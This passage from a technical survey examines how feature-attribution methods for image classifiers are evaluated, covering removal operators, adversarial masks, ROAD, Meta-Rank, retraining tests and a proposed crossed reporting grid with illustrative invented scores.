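Even so, the subsets may matter in practice. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. When Carter and colleagues dropped a fifth of the pixels at random in both training and testing, the subsets grew, and the ResNet20's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on corrupted images but fell by 1.5 points on clean ones. This could mean the network relied less on a few fragile pixels. But training with missing pixels would also change its response to masked images, whatever it relied on before.

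### Telling an attack from an explanation

Suppose an optimized mask covers a small part of a photograph and lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.05. An evaluator can run several tests on the mask, provided the optimizer didn't already use them.

**Changing the removal operator** can help distinguish a mask that hides evidence from one that attacks the model. If the mask covers the dog's face, replacing those pixels with grey, replacing them with noise, or blurring them strongly should each lower the output. If the mask draws grey shapes in the sky, blurring the same pixels changes almost nothing in the image, so the output should recover. Recovery under inpainting is weaker evidence of an attack, because inpainting may restore part of the face.

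Dabkowski and Gal avoid filling by cropping the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted region. Their score is $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$, where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the picture and $p$ is the probability of the class for the crop, and lower is better. A crop that covers a quarter of the picture and has a class probability of 0.9 scores −1.28. If the mask is scattered over the whole picture, $a$ is 1 and the score can't fall below zero. A bad map can still score well. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, a blob in the centre of every picture scored −0.97, better than their own method's −0.90, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

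An evaluator can test a mask by revealing only the highlighted region. If the network then recognizes the dog, the region contains enough evidence for that label, at least with this background. The evaluator should also try to produce an equally convincing mask for "cat", because if the method can do this for any label, its success with "dog" shows little. If the network doesn't recognize the dog, the mask may be adversarial, or the network may need the region together with something else. Adding other parts of the dog one at a time would help distinguish these cases.

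An evaluator can test a mask by moving or smoothing it slightly. A mask over a face still covers most of it after a shift of 3 pixels, so the output should stay low. A finely tuned pattern should lose most of its effect. Thin objects are an exception, because the same shift can uncover a spider's leg completely. If the optimizer already jittered the mask, as in Fong and Vedaldi's method, the evaluator needs a different change, such as a small rotation.

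One check is to apply the mask to a network with a different architecture. If that network also stops recognizing the dog, the mask has probably removed something that both networks use, although some adversarial patterns fool several networks. If the second network isn't affected, the mask may still be a valid explanation, because the first network may use a cue that the second doesn't, and an explanation of the first network ought to show it. For example, a mask that removes the printed characters from the X-rays would presumably not affect a network trained without them.

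Zhou and Shah's check with planted words can be adapted to images. An evaluator can train a network on photographs in which a small printed mark is the only reliable clue to the label, then see whether the mask covers the mark. A mask that destroys the prediction without covering the mark is an attack. If the mask does cover it, the method can find evidence of that size and contrast, though it may still produce an attack when the real evidence is spread over a whole animal.

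## Tests that depend less on one removal operator

Most proposals for better tests address only the problem that rankings of attribution methods change with the removal operator. A test that gives the same ranking under every operator can still favour a method that uses the same operator as the test.

### Adding the gains from both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues combine the two removal orders. Let $M$ be a method's average output under most-relevant-first removal, $L$ its average under least-relevant-first removal, and $h$ the average for a random order. The gains over the random order are $h - M$ and $L - h$, and their sum is

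$$(h - M) + (L - h) = L - M$$

Several of the comparisons above use the sum of the two gains, called the symmetric relevance gain, as their symmetric score. The random-order term cancels in the sum. The two gains are at most $h$ and $1 - h$, so their sum can't exceed 1, whatever the operator.

The cancellation alone can't change a ranking, because $h$ is the same for every method in a given test. Rankings become steadier because the removal order in which methods' scores can differ more has more influence on the sum. The table shows this with invented scores for two methods.

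| Operator | Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive, $h = 0.1$ | A | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Destructive, $h = 0.1$ | B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mild, $h = 0.8$ | A | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Mild, $h = 0.8$ | B | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

B scores better than A twice, by 0.01 each time, on tests where the methods' scores can't differ much. A has the better sum with both operators.

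Across the 40 set-ups, the symmetric relevance gain produced 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate orders, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. LRP's score also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the most-relevant-first gain and 0.11 for the least-relevant-first gain. Such a small variation in their sum implies that the two gains had a correlation of about −0.98, so an operator that increased one reduced the other by nearly as much.

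Picard and colleagues repeated the test on their ResNet-50 with 12 attribution methods and 10 operators, and found the symmetric ranking as unstable as the deletion and insertion rankings. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not tried operators that remove enough information. This explanation is only partly convincing, because both studies included the mean colour. Picard and colleagues also ranked more methods, which makes near-ties more likely, and used the network's raw output, for which the sum has no fixed maximum. They plot the result without reporting rank correlations, so we can't tell how many of the changes are swaps between nearly tied methods.

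The symmetric relevance gain does not remove the advantage of a shared operator. For an additive model it exactly doubles it. Removing the top $k$ features and removing all the others lower the output by amounts that add up to the total drop, so

$$f(R(x,u_k)) + f(R(x,N \setminus u_k)) = f(x) + f(R(x,N))$$

Averaging over $k$ gives $M + L = f(x) + f(R(x,N))$, and therefore

$$L - M = f(x) + f(R(x,N)) - 2M$$

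The difference between $L$ and the deletion score $M$ counts any lead in $M$ twice. In the three-feature linear example with the zero-reference test, the matched order has $M = 4.00$ and $L = 5.00$, and the mismatched order has $M = 4.25$ and $L = 4.75$. The matched order therefore leads by 0.25 on $M$ and by 0.50 on the difference. On a real network the lead can grow by more, as it did for the Shapley values that matched the test's operator. The experiment with 40 set-ups was unlikely to reveal this, because integrated gradients was the only method in it with a reference input to choose.

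### Filling pixels so that the mask leaves no trace

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) investigated why the two removal orders disagree. They studied tests that retrain the classifier on images with the top-ranked pixels removed. In these tests, the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heat map marks the object, so the test removes it, but the retrained classifier can still determine the side from the location of the missing pixels. Its accuracy stays high, so the heat map gets a bad score.

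They express this in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $m$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the filled image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid m) + I(C;m) - I(C;m \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third offsets it if the mask is hard to recover from the filled image. A fixed fill colour makes the filled pixels easy to find, so the third term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the mask's information.

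The masks leaked much of the information needed to identify the class. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained only on masks from one variant of integrated gradients, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images. This makes it more plausible that pixel positions also revealed the class in Carter and colleagues' experiment with 5% of the pixels.

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

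$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Noisy linear imputation fills each missing pixel with an average of its neighbours. When some of those neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognize the exact averages. A small network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a fixed colour, and many more when they were filled by noisy linear imputation.

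The table gives rank correlations between versions of the test. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The eight methods were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and three noise-averaged variants of each.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
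| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now changed the ranking so little. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for retraining with a fixed colour.

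The leak explains only part of this. The two rankings also came to agree without retraining, when the classifier could not learn what the masks reveal. In that case, the likelier reason is that the filled images look more like the training data.

ROAD still uses one operator, but none of the eight methods shared it, so the experiment measured agreement between rankings, not the advantage of matching the test's operator. An occlusion method could fill pixels in the same way and would probably gain from it, since Shapley values gained from matching the cv2 operator, which also works from the surrounding pixels.

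### Averaging over models and datasets

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (ECCV 2024), Duan, Li and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on six network architectures and four image datasets, giving 26 test cases across both removal orders. They define a strong rank correlation as one above 0.8. The methods' rankings correlated strongly in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the model changed, and in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed. Rankings from the two removal orders did not correlate strongly in any of nine comparisons. The ranking was stable only across checkpoints of a single training run.

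They also tried ROAD on four cases, covering both removal orders for two models trained on different datasets. None of the correlations between cases was strong, and they conclude that ROAD does no better than simple ablation. Four cases is a small sample, though, and the result conflicts less with the original one than it seems to. The correlations of 0.58 and 0.61 that Rong and colleagues reported were not strong by the same standard, and ROAD was designed to reconcile the removal orders, not different networks.

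Their alternative, Meta-Rank, combines the rankings from all 26 cases. For each pair of methods, it computes the share $P$ of cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$, and then finds scores $\kappa$ that best satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A method that wins 20 of the 26 cases, for example, should score 1.20 more than its opponent. (If it wins all of them, the right side is infinite and needs adjustment.) Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The other five scored below zero, including LRP with −0.22.

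Blücher and colleagues found nearly the opposite. On their cv2 test, LRP had a symmetric relevance gain of 0.35, while gradient times input had only 0.05, or 0.19 with absolute values. Much of the difference may be because they removed 25 large regions, while Duan and colleagues removed pixels.

The operator may also affect the results, because Duan and colleagues did not vary it. They expect the bias from masking to become more neutral as the test cases become more diverse, but a bias that all the cases share doesn't average out. If the ablation sets pixels to zero, as is common, the three methods with positive scores are also the ones a zero-reference test should favour. Meta-Rank could address this by varying the operator as well and leaving out cases in which a method and the test use the same one.

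### An image with no features

Picard and colleagues designed a reference image for each network. The image is meant to give the network no evidence for any class while still producing internal features similar to those produced by the training data.

They build it from waves. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase, which sets the wave's position. They fix the magnitudes $r$ at the dataset average, so the image has a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. An optimizer then adjusts the phases $\varphi$ to bring the values in the network's second-to-last layer, $f_\ell$, as close to zero as possible:

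$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$$

The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. If the optimizer brings its objective to zero, the final layer returns only its biases, so the image contributes nothing to any class. A test can then remove a pixel by replacing it with the same pixel from the optimized image $x^*$.

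The new reference image removed information more efficiently than the existing operators did, as measured by the drop in raw class scores, while keeping the altered photographs closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues show this in a plot but give no figures for the size of the improvement.

The optimizer works only on the complete image $x^*$, but most of a deletion curve comes from mixtures of the photograph and $x^*$, which the objective doesn't control. Zero features also don't guarantee that an image is close to the training data, because its distance to the nearest training image is the length of the shortest training feature vector, which may be large. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer may fail to find the best image.

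They don't report how attribution methods rank with the new image. The image also differs greatly from one network to another, so comparing heat maps across networks would require a different removal operator for each. And an attribution method can use $x^*$ as its own reference, in which case the method and its evaluation again share a removal operator.

### Keeping features and fine-tuning

Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random order under remove and retrain (ROAR), the retraining test proposed by Hooker and colleagues. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues blame this result partly on negative attributions.

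ROAR removes features from the highest attribution down, so features with strongly negative attributions remain in the image. They can lie on the object itself, because the probability of each class depends on the raw scores of all classes. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and a feature raises the raw score for "kite" from 3 to 4 and the score for the other class from 1 to 3. The probability of "kite" falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the feature gets a negative attribution even though it is evidence for "kite". After ROAR removes the stronger evidence, a retrained classifier can learn to use this feature, and its high accuracy counts against the heat map.

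Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy after retraining means a better heat map. To save time, they replace retraining with fine-tuning. The fastest version freezes the hidden layers and updates only the final one. It needs about a hundredth of the computation if it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs. A second test removes features in descending order of absolute attribution, so strongly negative ones are also removed early. The table gives the area between the accuracy curves of these two tests (higher is better).

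| Attribution method | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | STL-10, EfficientNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.1 | 30.1 |

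On the three small datasets, integrated gradients came first under every version of the tests that keeps the top features. Cai and colleagues expected this from theory and take it as support for their tests. However, the tests replace removed features with the same reference value that integrated gradients uses. The other two methods in the small experiments use no reference value, so part of the lead may come from this match. Cai and colleagues defend the match by arguing that a different replacement value would ignore the comparison that the attribution makes. That is a fair reason to run a matched test, but it means that the win can't validate the test. The match also doesn't guarantee a good result, since integrated gradients did hardly better than random on the Swin transformer.

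If a mask's shape reveals the class, accuracy stays high, which lowers a heat map's score in ROAR but raises it when the test keeps the top features. Freezing the hidden layers probably limits how much the classifier can learn from that shape, but training on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would be a more direct check.

### Single deletions and known answers

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) fine-tunes the classifier on ImageNet before computing any heat maps, with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images. The patch's position doesn't depend on the class or on any attribution method, so it can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned classifier can be used to test all the methods.

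The test first fine-tunes the classifier on images with one missing patch, so that images with a deleted patch resemble its training data. It then deletes the patches of an image one at a time, records each drop in the raw class score, and computes the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% on images without their most damaging patch, and from 76.1% to 76.9% on complete images. Fine-tuning took about seven hours, and the heat maps then explain the fine-tuned classifier instead of the original.

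This test largely answers the out-of-distribution objection but makes the matching problem worse. The drops are themselves occlusion attributions with a zero reference, so a method that runs occlusion with the same patches and reference gets a perfect correlation by construction, as in Zhou and Shah's theorem for single words. Methods such as RISE are at a disadvantage because they remove many patches at once, while the classifier was trained with only one missing. The test also can't detect redundant evidence, since it never removes two patches together.

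A test with known answers can score attributions without removing features. AttributionLab compares a heat map with the pixels that a hand-built network uses, and Zhou and Shah compare a ranking with the words they planted. This scoring doesn't directly favor any removal operator, although a poor operator can still damage a method's attributions. However, a method may do well on these tests and badly on an ordinary classifier.

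### Changing features slightly instead of removing them

An evaluator can also change the top-ranked features slightly instead of removing them. In an adversarial version, an optimizer searches for the small change to those features that lowers the output most. The test needs no reference value, so it can detect that a black pixel matters even when removal would set it to black.

It does need a limit on the size of the change, and that limit favours certain methods. If each feature of a linear model can move by at most $\epsilon$, changing the features in the set $u$ can lower the output by

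$$\epsilon \sum_{i \in u} |w_i|$$

In an adversarial test, the best ranking sorts features by the size of the gradient, as in the tests that add noise. The test therefore favors gradients instead of methods with the right reference value. On a deep network, it may also reward methods for ranking easily attacked pixels highly, even if the network didn't rely on those pixels for the original prediction.

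A directed test also checks whether the direction of the output change matches the attribution's sign, which can penalize a correct attribution. In the linear example with the reference $(3, 0, 2)$, feature 3 has the value 1, the weight 2 and the attribution −2, because its value is below the reference. Raising the feature raises the output, which looks inconsistent with a negative attribution. But the attribution measures the effect of having the value 1 instead of 2, not the effect of increasing the feature from 1.

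### A crossed reporting grid

The choice of operator still matters in all of these tests, but an evaluator can report how much. The following protocol combines ideas from the studies above and is not an established standard. It extends the comparisons by Pham and colleagues and by Blücher and colleagues, which pair different operators in the method with different operators in the test.

1. Fix the model, the images, the regions and the number of model runs each method may use. Choose operators that differ in kind, since two flat colours would give nearly the same result.
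2. Set one operator aside before computing any scores. Don't use it in an attribution method, to choose settings, or to pick the best of several heat maps.
3. Run every method that removes features with each of the other operators, and score all the heat maps on every test. Mark the matched cells. Methods that remove nothing, such as LRP, get one row.
4. Report both removal orders as gains over a random order, along with their sum and the height of the random curve.
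5. Resample the images to estimate the uncertainty of each rank.

The table shows such a grid with invented symmetric relevance gains for 500 photographs. Bold marks the matched cells.

| Method and its operator | Test with mean colour | Test with inpainting | Test with training patches (set aside) | Rank on the last test, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, mean colour | **0.36** | 0.29 | 0.30 | 2–3 |
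| Occlusion, inpainting | 0.31 | **0.35** | 0.31 | 1–3 |
| LRP, none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1–2 |

Each version of occlusion beats LRP only on the test that shares its operator. The matched occlusion scores average 0.355 and the mismatched ones 0.300, so sharing the operator adds about 0.055. The two versions' average scores over the first two tests differ by only 0.005. Researchers who reported only the first column could claim that occlusion with mean colour was best, but the full grid wouldn't support that claim. LRP scores highest on the held-out operator, but the intervals overlap, so the evidence for ranking it first is weak.

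To get the intervals, the evaluator draws 500 photographs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and ranks the methods by their average scores on that sample. After 1,000 draws, the interval for a method covers the middle 95% of its ranks. Every method must use the same draw, because some photographs are harder than others for all of them. Duan and colleagues found that changing the model or dataset can also reorder the methods. The intervals don't account for this, so the evaluator should repeat the grid on at least one other network.

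The operator set aside can still resemble one method's operator more than another's. For instance, diffusion inpainting may favour an occlusion method that uses cv2 inpainting. Setting aside each operator in turn would reveal this, if the evaluator repeats any tuning each time. If the methods are tuned by searching for the best score, the grid also needs the checks for adversarial masks, since some attacks work with several operators.

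For a text classifier, the operators could be deleting a word, replacing it with a mask token, and replacing it with a language model's suggestion. Input marginalization's only matched cell would be in the last column, and the table would show both its win and its last place under plain deletion.
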